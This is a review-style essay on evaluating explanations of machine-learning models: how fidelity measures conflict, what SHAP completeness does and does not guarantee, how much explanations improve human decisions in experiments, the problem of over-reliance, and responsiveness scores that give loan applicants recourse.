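Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which changes the researcher tests. If she removes one factor at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.3, so attributions of 0, 0 and 0.3 predict every result perfectly. If she removes all three factors together, the score falls by 0.9, but those attributions predict a fall of only 0.3. Attributions of 0.3 for each factor predict the second result exactly but get the first test wrong, because they predict that removing the missed payment alone will lower the score.

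Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the test makes tiny changes to single inputs, the most accurate explanation is the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input. If the test removes inputs one at a time, the most accurate explanation is the drop in score from each removal. If it removes groups of inputs chosen at random in a particular way, Shapley values are the most accurate. Several rival methods are therefore each the most accurate for some choice of changes.

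Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their example uses a model with four inputs, whose score never falls when an input is added, so the conflict does not depend on erratic model behaviour. Of the three sets of attributions they compare, the one ranked first by infidelity is ranked last by both other measures.

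### Attributions that add up

For feature attributions, completeness usually has its narrower, arithmetical sense. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they call this property local accuracy. When all the inputs are present, it requires that

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output, φ₀ is a starting value and the other terms are the attributions of the *m* inputs. If the starting value is the average output, the attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

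Completeness constrains only the total, so in the example, attributing the entire 0.9 to the short credit history would satisfy it. SHAP also requires that an input missing from the case get zero attribution, and that an input's attribution not fall if a change to the model makes its contribution at least as large in every combination. Only the Shapley values meet all these conditions. They are 0.3 for each of the three factors, with A and B splitting the 0.6 that either would have produced alone.

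The result still depends on the choice of value function, the rule that determines the model's score for an applicant when some inputs are absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes this choice has already been made. A researcher might replace absent inputs with those of an average applicant or an approved one. If the comparison applicant also has a short credit history, that factor's attribution falls from 0.3 to 0. The other two factors still get 0.3 each, and the attributions, which now total 0.6, are just as complete as before.

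An explanation can satisfy completeness and still leave out what the recipient wants to know. Suppose a model uses only income. It gives an applicant on $60,000 an approval score of 0.7 and a comparison applicant on $30,000 a score of 0.2. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.5, the difference between their scores, whether an income of $62,000 would raise the first applicant's score or, because of a quirk in the model, lower it.

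Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is widespread. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. Suppose an applicant uses such a method to find out whether raising one input will raise or lower his score. If the model is moderately flexible, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Raising an input with a positive attribution may not help him, and an input with zero attribution may still affect his score.

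This is a worst-case result, and attributions give the correct answer for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For the applicant, that means entering different incomes and seeing how the model's output changes.

An accurate explanation of one model can also be a poor guide to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and place every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income might swap places when the bank retrains on the same data. An applicant could still learn from an accurate ranking about the model that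 refused him, but he would learn less about what lenders generally look for.

### Accuracy about what?

Shanklin and colleagues try to make sense of the conflicting measures by breaking each one into three parts. The first is a set of comparisons, which determines the altered inputs the model will receive. The second is an assessment, which determines what counts as a good response to each. The third is an aggregation rule, which turns the assessments into one number. In symbols, with ω for a comparison drawn from a distribution ν, ℓ for the assessment and *A* for the aggregation rule:

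fidelity = *A*[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

They rewrite eight existing measures in this form and show that each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Four of them look like this:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs changed in ways the researcher chooses | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, with a minus sign | Average |
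| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features kept | How well the score holds up | Average (of one comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | The input with the named features removed | How far the score falls | Average (of one comparison) |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced with baseline values | The actual fall, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |

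The aggregation rule can matter as much as the comparisons. For example, doubling every attribution doesn't change the correlation, because larger attributions still go with larger falls. It usually does change infidelity, because it doubles the predicted falls.

Shanklin and colleagues prefer the explanation that the measures differ because they test different claims about the model, though all share a general idea of fidelity. Other possible explanations are that researchers have rival ideas of what fidelity is, or that the measures estimate the same quantity with different errors.

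They argue that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and that a list of features is not yet a definite claim. Someone who gives "missed payment" as the explanation for the refusal might mean that the missed payment was enough to produce most of the score, which is true. She might instead mean that the score would have been lower without the missed payment, which is false because of the debt in collection. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second, and both results are correct.

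Attributions are ambiguous in the same way. A person could read them as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking of features, or as a way to pick out the top few. Rudin's surrogate that mentions race is also ambiguous. It may accurately summarize who gets high risk scores, but it is wrong as an account of what the model uses.

Before testing an explanation, someone has to decide how to interpret it, which depends partly on how it will be used. An engineer should look at sufficiency to learn whether the model could have reached its output from a suspicious feature alone, and at comprehensiveness to learn whether deleting that feature from this case would change the output. Besides use, Shanklin and colleagues consider the explanation's form and the rules of the institution that gives it, and they apply all three to a bank's method of choosing reasons for credit denials.

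Their framework admits only measures that assess a model by its scores on the original and altered inputs, so the eight measures share a standard of accuracy, as would be expected. Someone could hold that a faithful explanation must also describe the model's internal computation. Two models might give the same output for every possible input but calculate it differently, and no measure in the framework could distinguish an accurate account of one from an accurate account of the other. Researchers may really disagree about whether fidelity requires that distinction. The framework also leaves out tests that retrain the model.

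### Whether use replaces fidelity

A defender of fidelity can accept nearly all of this and reply that, as with van Fraassen's why-questions, the model determines the answer to whatever question the recipient chooses. On this view, Shanklin and colleagues have refined fidelity without replacing it. They describe their own work as a way of choosing among measures of fidelity.

The reply seems right, and it also explains what is wrong with the uniform advice about card balances. The advice is false for some applicants if the bank presents it as the reason for each refusal. It might be true as general advice on getting credit, but then it no longer explains the refusal. A score based only on benefits would not distinguish between these two uses. Explanations could also score well because they help for reasons unrelated to the model, as random heatmaps sometimes have.

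But if, as this reply implies, a fidelity score makes sense only once someone has specified the claim, then a general ranking of explanation methods by fidelity, with no mention of purpose, is little help to a lender deciding which one to buy. A lender could also choose whichever measure favours the explanation it would like to give.

A faithful explanation can also answer the wrong question. The bank could tell an applicant, with perfect accuracy, that one obscure item in his file had no effect on his score. This would be useless to him, but no measure of fidelity would penalise it. Biecek and Samek judge a method good if it provides a measurable benefit, and this explanation would fail that test. They also object when reviewers demand studies with ordinary users for tools that only developers will see.

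### Which properties people want for which uses

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, each of whom considered one application, such as evaluating loans or diagnosing illness. The experts rated how important each of 12 properties of an explanation would be for several uses of it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings differed significantly between uses but not between applications.

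This section uses "completeness" in its broad sense. Liao and colleagues defined a complete explanation as one that covers all the components the AI uses or generalises to many of its recommendations.

| What the explanation is for | Fidelity | Completeness | Rank of completeness among 12 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | 4.54 | 4.37 | 3rd |
| Learning about the subject the model deals with | 4.20 | 4.00 | 5th |
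| Adjusting how the system works for oneself | 4.26 | 3.80 | 7th |
| Improving a model | 4.61 | 3.67 | 6th |
| Judging what the system can do | 4.09 | 3.23 | 11th |
| Making a decision with the system's advice | 4.14 | 3.11 | 12th |

Completeness averaged 3.70 across all uses, but demand for it was clearly higher for auditing and learning. Both require knowledge that carries over to other cases. An auditor who sees only part of the model may miss the part that breaks the law. For a single decision, completeness ranked last, and one expert explained that it mattered more to someone who needed to understand the whole system.

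Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 people recruited online about a personal investment tool. Most knew little or nothing about explainable AI. These participants did not rate model improvement. They too wanted completeness most for auditing (4.19) and learning (4.09) and least for decisions (3.59), though the differences were smaller.

Fidelity had the highest average rating in both groups. For making a decision, however, the experts rated it slightly below being able to ask follow-up questions and knowing how certain the model was. For judging what a system can do, they ranked it fourth, behind properties such as being easy to understand.

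Both groups rated fidelity above actionability (helping the user decide what to do next) for every use they considered. The survey asked how important each property was for accomplishing a task, so a high rating for fidelity means that people expected accurate explanations to be useful. The ratings are therefore consistent with judging explanations by their use. Liao and colleagues suggest that actionability did not stand out because more specific properties, such as being easy to understand, captured the same needs better.

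The samples were small, and the researchers recruited the experts through their own professional contacts. The ratings are also opinions about imagined situations. No participant had to use an explanation to audit a model or decide on a loan.

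## Explanations that improve a decision

Experts can say how much fidelity a loan officer needs, but researchers can tell whether an explanation helps her only by studying her decisions. Guo and colleagues propose a way to measure how much an explanation helps and to judge whether that amount is large or small. In their lay summary, they say researchers should ask whether a task contains useful information that an explanation could reveal, whether people already use that information, and whether the explanation improves their decisions.

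An experiment can answer the last question by comparing people who receive the explanation with people who do not. The other two questions help interpret the result. If accuracy hardly changes, the explanation may be poor, or there may have been little room to improve.

### Putting a decision into numbers

Guo and colleagues use statistical decision theory to describe a decision. In their main example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy.

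- The state is the fact that matters and that she does not know, namely whether the patient has the disease.
- The action is her choice to order a biopsy or not.
- The utility function gives a score to each combination of action and state.
- The signal is what she can learn before choosing, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation of the prediction.

Suppose a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy always scores 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk of disease is above 50%. Suppose also that half the patients have a 70% risk and the other half have a 10% risk, and that someone who read their records perfectly could tell the two groups apart.

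Someone who knows nothing about individual patients has to make the same decision for all of them. Performing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.4 on average, because 40% of patients have the disease. Performing none scores 0.5, so that is the best fixed action.

The ideal Bayesian agent is an imaginary decision-maker who knows exactly how signals and states go together. It works out each patient's risk and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Here it orders biopsies for the high-risk group, which scores 0.7, and none for the low-risk group, which scores 0.5. Its average is 0.60, and nobody with the same information can do better. In symbols:

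best fixed action: R₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

ideal agent: Rₓ = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] ]

*u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for action *a* in state *s*, *x* is the information about one case, and E means the average. In the first formula, the agent picks one action for all cases. In the second, the agent picks the best action for each case, and the formula averages the results.

### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

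Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both. Suppose the agent plans to order a biopsy whenever a heatmap highlights the left lung. It can compute the heatmap itself from the X-ray and the prediction, so it doesn't need to be given one. The same is true of any other plan that uses the explanation, so receiving the explanation cannot raise the best possible score. It cannot lower the score either, because the agent can ignore the explanation.

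The model's prediction is redundant for the same reason. The model computed it from the inputs, so it contains no information about the patient that the inputs lack.

The proof does not cover a recipient who lacks some of the inputs. If a loan officer sees only a summary of an application, an explanation may reveal a missed payment, which would be new information even to an ideal agent.

Explanations can help even people who have all the inputs, because people do not use them perfectly. Guo and colleagues consider a person who sees the evidence unclearly, like a doctor who cannot make out a faint pattern in an X-ray. A highlight may be easier for her to use than the image. They also consider someone who knows the odds but does not always act on them, perhaps for lack of time. This person can compare the highlighted features with the ones they would have used, judge how likely the prediction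 is to be right, and follow it when it probably is.

A person with no idea how symptoms or predictions relate to the disease can't compare a heatmap with anything he knows. He needs a direct statement about the patient, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### The three values of explanation

Without an explanation, suppose the doctor orders biopsies for 60% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk ones:

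high-risk group: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

low-risk group: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

Without an explanation, her average score is 0.52. With one, she orders biopsies for 80% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group. Her score is then 0.66 for the high-risk group and 0.46 for the low-risk group, which raises her average to 0.56.

| Measure | Comparison | Value here |
|---|---|---|
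| Theoretic value of explanation | The ideal agent with information about each case, against the best fixed action | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | The ideal agent with information about each case, against an ideal agent who sees only what people decided without the explanation | 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 |
| Behavioral value of explanation | People with the explanation, against people without it | 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04 |

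The explanation achieved half of the gain still available to the doctor. The same 0.04 improvement would look much less impressive if she could have gained 0.40.

The theoretic value depends on the task and is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because researchers can calculate the value before they recruit participants. If the value is close to zero, even a perfect explanation could not improve decisions much, and researchers should test their explanations on another task.

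The human-complementary value measures the information in people's decisions, not how well they decide. In this example, 55% of the patients the doctor selects for biopsy have the disease, compared with 30% of the others, so an ideal agent who saw only her decisions would copy them and get the same score, 0.52. But a confused doctor who ordered biopsies for every low-risk patient and no high-risk ones would score 0.30. An ideal agent would reverse all his decisions and score 0.60, so the human-complementary value would be zero, even though an explanation that corrected his mistake would double his score. Researchers therefore need to look at people's actual scores as well.

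### Estimates from chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied their method to a large collection of hospital records and chest X-rays to study heart dysfunction, which they identified from blood tests. They again scored a decision not to biopsy as 0.5. They estimated the theoretic value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from the best fixed action.

They also calculated how much an ideal agent could learn from an explanation without seeing the case. It could learn more from similar cases than from LIME or SHAP scores. But every type of explanation contained far less information than the case itself, so a doctor would still have to rely mostly on the X-ray.

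The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions captured almost none of the available gain. But Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule-based model to radiologists' reports, rather than collecting them from doctors. No doctor used the explanations either, so the example has no behavioral value. It shows how the calculation works but provides little evidence about medicine.

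The theoretic value is also hard to estimate when every case is unique. An agent who memorised a set of X-rays and their diagnoses would get them all right without learning anything general. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and accept a grouping only if it works almost as well on cases they held back. But grouping can discard details that a person would notice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal agent's score is therefore a guaranteed upper limit only for people who see the same grouped information, and participants in existing experiments did not.

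### Two experiments with different controls

The reanalysis of two earlier experiments provides better evidence about people. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other workers wrote the deceptive ones for pay. A simple linear model got 87% right.

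Some participants saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model. Guo and colleagues write in their main text that LIME produced these heatmaps, but Lai and Tan made them directly from the model's weights. The heatmaps were therefore about as faithful to the model as heatmaps can be, although the shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Another group saw the same number of words highlighted at random. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

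| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The group that saw only the prediction is the right control for measuring what explanations add. Guo and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose by 0.10 with real heatmaps, 0.08 with similar reviews and 0.07 with random heatmaps. The uncertainty ranges for real heatmaps (0.07 to 0.13) and random heatmaps (0.03 to 0.10) overlap.

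In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) set a harder test. They noticed that in earlier experiments, including one on loan defaults, the model alone did better than people who used its explanations. When that is so, anything that persuades people to follow the model will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose beer and book reviews that the model could classify as positive or negative with 84% accuracy, close to people's own. Their control group saw the model's recommendations and its confidence in each.

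People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right, more than people or the model did alone. When they also saw highlights of the words that supported the recommendation, accuracy was 88%. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, no type of explanation raised accuracy on either set of reviews by more than one percentage point. Highlighting words for both possible answers lowered accuracy on the beer reviews by two points.

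Guo and colleagues attribute the different results to how much people's decisions could still improve. In the deception task, decisions made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. In the sentiment task, people's decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations. A pilot study without explanations could have shown this in advance, and the researchers could have avoided testing explanations with so little potential.

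The control conditions suggest another reason. Lai and Tan's control group did not know how accurate the model was, and a sentence about its accuracy helped people slightly more than the heatmap did. Bansal and colleagues' control group already had a confidence score for every review. Part of the heatmap's apparent benefit may therefore have come from making people trust a model they had no other reason to trust.

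### Why random heatmaps helped

People followed the model's prediction on 78.7% of reviews when they saw real heatmaps and on 73.4% when they saw random ones. Both kinds increased trust compared with the prediction alone. Suppose someone follows the model on 78.7% of reviews without any ability to tell when it is right. She would be correct when she followed a right prediction or rejected a wrong one:

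0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

People with real heatmaps scored 0.725, so extra trust in an accurate model could account for nearly all of their success. Lai and Tan did find that real heatmaps persuaded people significantly more often than random ones, and concluded that people got some information from the weights. But participants with real heatmaps were not significantly more likely to follow correct predictions than incorrect ones.

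Other uninformative details also increased trust. When Lai and Tan falsely told people that the model was 50% accurate, no better than tossing a coin, people followed it more often than when they heard nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

The random heatmaps had a behavioral value of 0.07 even though they contained no information about how the model worked. This is a problem for judging explanations only by their use. One response is to compare real explanations with random ones, as drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo. By that measure, the real heatmaps added only about 0.03. But to design a placebo, researchers have to know which explanations describe the model, so this comparison also depends on fidelity.

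The benefit also depended on the quality of the model. If the model had been right only 40% of the time, following it more often without knowing when it was right would have made people less accurate. A bank that measures how much an explanation helps with a good model cannot assume the explanation will still help after the model deteriorates, when the bank most needs its loan officers to object.

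Fidelity correctly separates the real heatmaps from the random ones, but a researcher who ranked the explanations by fidelity might have expected a much larger difference in accuracy. High fidelity did not give participants a reliable way to spot the model's mistakes. Fidelity to the model's reasoning also does not explain why a sentence about the model's track record worked so well.

### Evidence from hundreds of experiments

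*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments like these and found no clear benefit from explanations. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues mistakenly call these 370 studies, but one experiment can produce several effect sizes, for example by testing several kinds of assistance.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Nearly half of the results involved explanations, but neither average differed significantly between experiments with explanations and experiments without them. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the experiments differed in many other ways, but it is still a poor record for explanations.

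Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the experiments gave explanations too little chance to help. Most never told participants whether their decisions had been correct, so participants could not learn when to rely on the model. In a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when participants got explanations without feedback, and 0.30 better when they got both.

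The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 effect sizes and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No experiment in the collection randomly varied whether people received feedback. Even if feedback helps, loan officers will find it hard to get, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Explanations have a somewhat better record in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Explanations were associated with significantly larger improvements over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because something else about those experiments may have caused it. The improvements would also be larger if explanations simply made people follow a model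 that was better than they were. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### Trusting wrong advice

Researchers usually define over-reliance on a model as accepting its wrong recommendations. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations whether or not they were correct. On beer reviews and on logic questions from a law school admission test, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

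Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on these reviews and learned to be wary of it.

Fluent explanations in ordinary language can lead people to follow more correct advice without helping them correct more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their overall record improved, but according to the paper, this should not be taken to show that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

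Persuasive explanations may be worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language model explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. They had no meaningful effect on average accuracy, and fewer of the people who saw persuasive explanations outperformed the model.

Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% accurate after also reading an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests why readers miss mistakes. Participants read chains of reasoning, some with planted errors, and their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion.

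However, counting the wrong recommendations that people accept is a crude way to measure over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation from a model. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the model was appropriate in only one case, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person making the decision had good reason to expect the model to do better than she would.

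By their definition, participants in the deception task relied on the model too little. Their own accuracy was close to chance and the model was right 87% of the time, so they should have followed it almost always. The heatmaps helped by getting them to follow it more often. The danger of following the model too often is greater in tasks like Bansal and colleagues' sentiment task, where people are about as accurate as the model and need to know when to disagree with it.

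### Whether people must be able to check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. Suppose a model predicts that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws the path, she can quickly check that it does not cross a wall. She can then accept the model's correct answers and spend her time on the mazes it got wrong. She and the model together can do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than she is.

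The test of success here is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. All five results in which the explanation let people verify the model's recommendation showed complementary performance. In 21 of the other 24, including one on lending, the team did not outperform both partners. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the model's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification.

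The same form of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. A highlighted sentence from a reliable source confirms that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review does not confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may be scathing. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment with similar results for language models, in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could check reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

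On this view, fidelity matters little for a single decision, because the path through the maze is just as easy to check if the model found its answer another way and drew the path afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that fidelity may matter more for debugging a model or learning what it can do.

If they are right, explanations have limited potential in lending, because nobody can verify today that an applicant will default next year. A loan officer can still check some of the facts behind a prediction, such as whether the salary on the application matches the payslip, and this could have caught the transposed digits in Anne's application. But that check would not show whether a correctly recorded salary is high enough.

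Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer, because it can help someone make better use of the other information she has. In the biopsy example, the doctor could not verify any patient's diagnosis before ordering a biopsy, but the explanation still improved her choices and raised her score by 0.04.

The example does not refute Fok and Weld, because their stricter test requires a person using the model to outperform the model alone. The explanation raised the doctor's score to 0.56, but a model that perfectly separated the two risk groups would score 0.60 on its own.

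The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still help. The hurried decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' account uses an explanation to estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, which is a weak form of verification. The accounts disagree about explanations that don't help a person check the prediction but do help them use information the model lacks.

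### Knowledge that only the person has

A doctor can often see things that are missing from the patient's record. Suppose all the low-risk patients who have the disease have a visible symptom that nobody has recorded. A doctor who ordered biopsies for those patients and for the whole high-risk group would score 0.55 on the low-risk group and 0.625 overall. An ideal agent limited to the records would score 0.60, so its score is no longer the most a doctor could achieve.

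Guo and colleagues propose testing for such knowledge by giving the ideal agent people's decisions as well as the model's inputs. If the agent's score rises, people must know something that the inputs do not contain, and the higher score becomes the new ceiling. The test misses knowledge that people have but do not act on. If a doctor notices the symptom but doesn't realise that it matters, her decisions will not reflect it, and the researchers will underestimate how much an explanation could help.

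Explanations might be especially valuable when a person knows something the model doesn't. If a loan officer learns that a model marked an applicant down for having no job, and she knows he started one last week, she has good reason to overrule it. An explanation that contains little information about repayment may therefore be more useful than one that contains a lot, if it shows her when to rely on her own knowledge. But explanations could also lead people to rely less on what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect. For one version of the explanations, the researchers asked a language model to condense an AI's reasoning into three reasons that supported its decision, so readers saw a one-sided case.

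### Choosing what to score

All three values depend on a utility function that someone has to choose. In the biopsy example, a patient who has no biopsy scores 0.5 whether he is healthy or has a disease that the doctor missed. If the patients and records stayed the same but this score were 0.8, the best policy would be never to order a biopsy, and the theoretic value would fall from 0.10 to zero. If the score were 0.4, the theoretic value would rise to 0.15.

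When the costs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every level of risk at which a decision-maker might switch from one action to the other. If one explanation gives the ideal agent at least as high a score as another at every level, it is at least as informative for any decision about that disease, whatever the costs. Often, though, each explanation scores higher than the other at some levels. They also suggest reporting the lowest theoretic value across all levels, but in the biopsy example this is zero, because a doctor who required a risk above 0.7 would never order a biopsy.

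This method can handle uncertainty about the losses from wrong decisions, but not about which question the user will ask. An explanation that best shows whether a patient is ill may be useless to an engineer who later wants to know whether the scanner is faulty. Guo and colleagues can analyse the engineer's decision too, and they have applied their framework to the internal features of a language model, but someone must first specify what the user needs to find out. People who keep explanations for uses they can't yet specify therefore have more reason to value fidelity and completeness.

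The score may miss some effects of an explanation. An average does not show who is harmed by the errors, so an explanation could raise accuracy while making decisions more biased. An explanation may also change what people want. A reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's plain-language blog post about the framework, gave the example of an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. A score based on regret would count this as a worse decision, even though she made it for reasons she cared about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have misspecified the decision problem.

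### Who answers for the decision

Another reader of Hullman's post objected that an explanation can be worth having even if it does not improve accuracy, because whoever makes a decision may be held responsible for it. A radiologist who could be blamed for a mistake may refuse to use an unexplained model, however accurate it is. She may be willing to use the model if an explanation gives her a meaningful way to review the model's reasoning.

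An experiment that requires everyone to use the model would miss this benefit. Researchers could measure it by offering some doctors an explained model and others an unexplained one, letting them choose whether to use it, and comparing all their decisions. If doctors ignored the unexplained model and scored 0.52, but adopted the explained one and scored 0.56, the explanation would have raised the score by 0.04, even if it didn't help them interpret the predictions.

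However, an explanation can make someone willing to take responsibility for a decision without making her able to exercise it. Fok and Weld doubt that a person meaningfully oversees a model that is far better than people if explanations merely lead her to trust it blindly. A loan officer in that position would be accountable for the model's mistakes without being any better at catching them, and the bank could still cite her signature as evidence that a human had reviewed each refusal.

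## Explanations that tell a person how to change an outcome

A loan officer can overrule a model, but a refused applicant usually has to change something about himself or his file. He needs recourse, the ability to get a different outcome by changing something within his control. Knowing why the bank refused him may not give him recourse, because the features that counted most against him may be ones he cannot usefully change. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses the example of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner whose application for a renovation loan is declined. A contrastive explanation helps Mario understand why the lender declined it, while a consequential recommendation advises him on what to do.

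### Reasons without recourse

An applicant cannot change some important features, such as age, and changing just one of the others may not be enough to reverse a decision. The earlier applicant had a missed payment, a debt in collection and a short credit history. If the bank refuses anyone whose refusal score is above 0.5, fixing only one of these problems won't help him, because his score will still be 0.6 or higher. He has to deal with both the missed payment and the debt, but he can't tell this from SHAP because it gives all three problems equal attributions.

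Sometimes a person can do nothing to change a model's decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a lending model that uses only two facts about an applicant: whether she is at least 60 and whether she has savings of at least 60,000. In the paper's invented data, applicants under 60 with high savings were the only group in which most people repaid. The most accurate model therefore approves that group and refuses everyone else. A 65-year-old with low savings is refused, and saving more would not change the decision.

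SHAP would still attribute her rejection equally to her savings and her age. The model approves a quarter of the people in the data, and either fact alone reduces that approval rate to zero, so each receives half the difference, or −0.125. Cheon and colleagues call explanations like this "reasons without recourse".

### Counting the changes that work

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing features by how often changing them would succeed. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to that feature that would produce the desired outcome:

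μⱼ(*x*) = (points in *R*ⱼ(*x*) that the model approves) ÷ (all points in *R*ⱼ(*x*))

Here *x* is the applicant's data, and *R*ⱼ(*x*) is the set of reachable points, meaning every version of the data he could bring about by changing feature *j*. To find these points, a researcher writes down rules for how the data can change. For example, age cannot change at will, and a count of late payments must be a whole number. The rules also cover knock-on effects, so an applicant who adds three years to his credit history also becomes three years older. The researcher then runs each reachable version through the model and counts the approvals.

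In their worked example, the model refuses an applicant who has three loans, no guarantor and is 24 years old.

| Feature he changes | Versions he can reach | Model's decision | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Two loans, one loan or none | Approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | With a guarantor | Approve | 1 |
| Age | None | None to count | 0 |

A counterfactual explanation could show the applicant that paying off one loan would get him approved. But US lenders' notices often name a feature without giving the amount or even the direction of the change needed. If the notice lists only "number of loans", he might pay off two and still be refused. Naming the guarantor is safer because the only change he can make to that feature would get him approved. Cheon and colleagues argue that when a notice gives no amounts, listing the most responsive features gives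 people the best chance of success.

If every feature scores zero, either the applicant has no recourse or he must change several features together. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning people who need to make joint changes. For people with no recourse, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. US lenders, however, would still have to give reasons by law.

When a feature has too many possible values to list, researchers can test a random sample of the points a person can reach. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) turns this into a statistical test that identifies applicants with few or no ways to get approved. A lender could test whether fewer than 1% of the points an applicant can reach would lead to a loan.

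### Results on three credit datasets

Cheon and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets: HELOC, with 5,842 applications for credit secured on a home; a German dataset of 1,000 applicants; and Give Me Some Credit, with 120,268 borrowers. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and two models that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They listed up to four reasons for every refusal, the number the US consumer finance regulator recommends.

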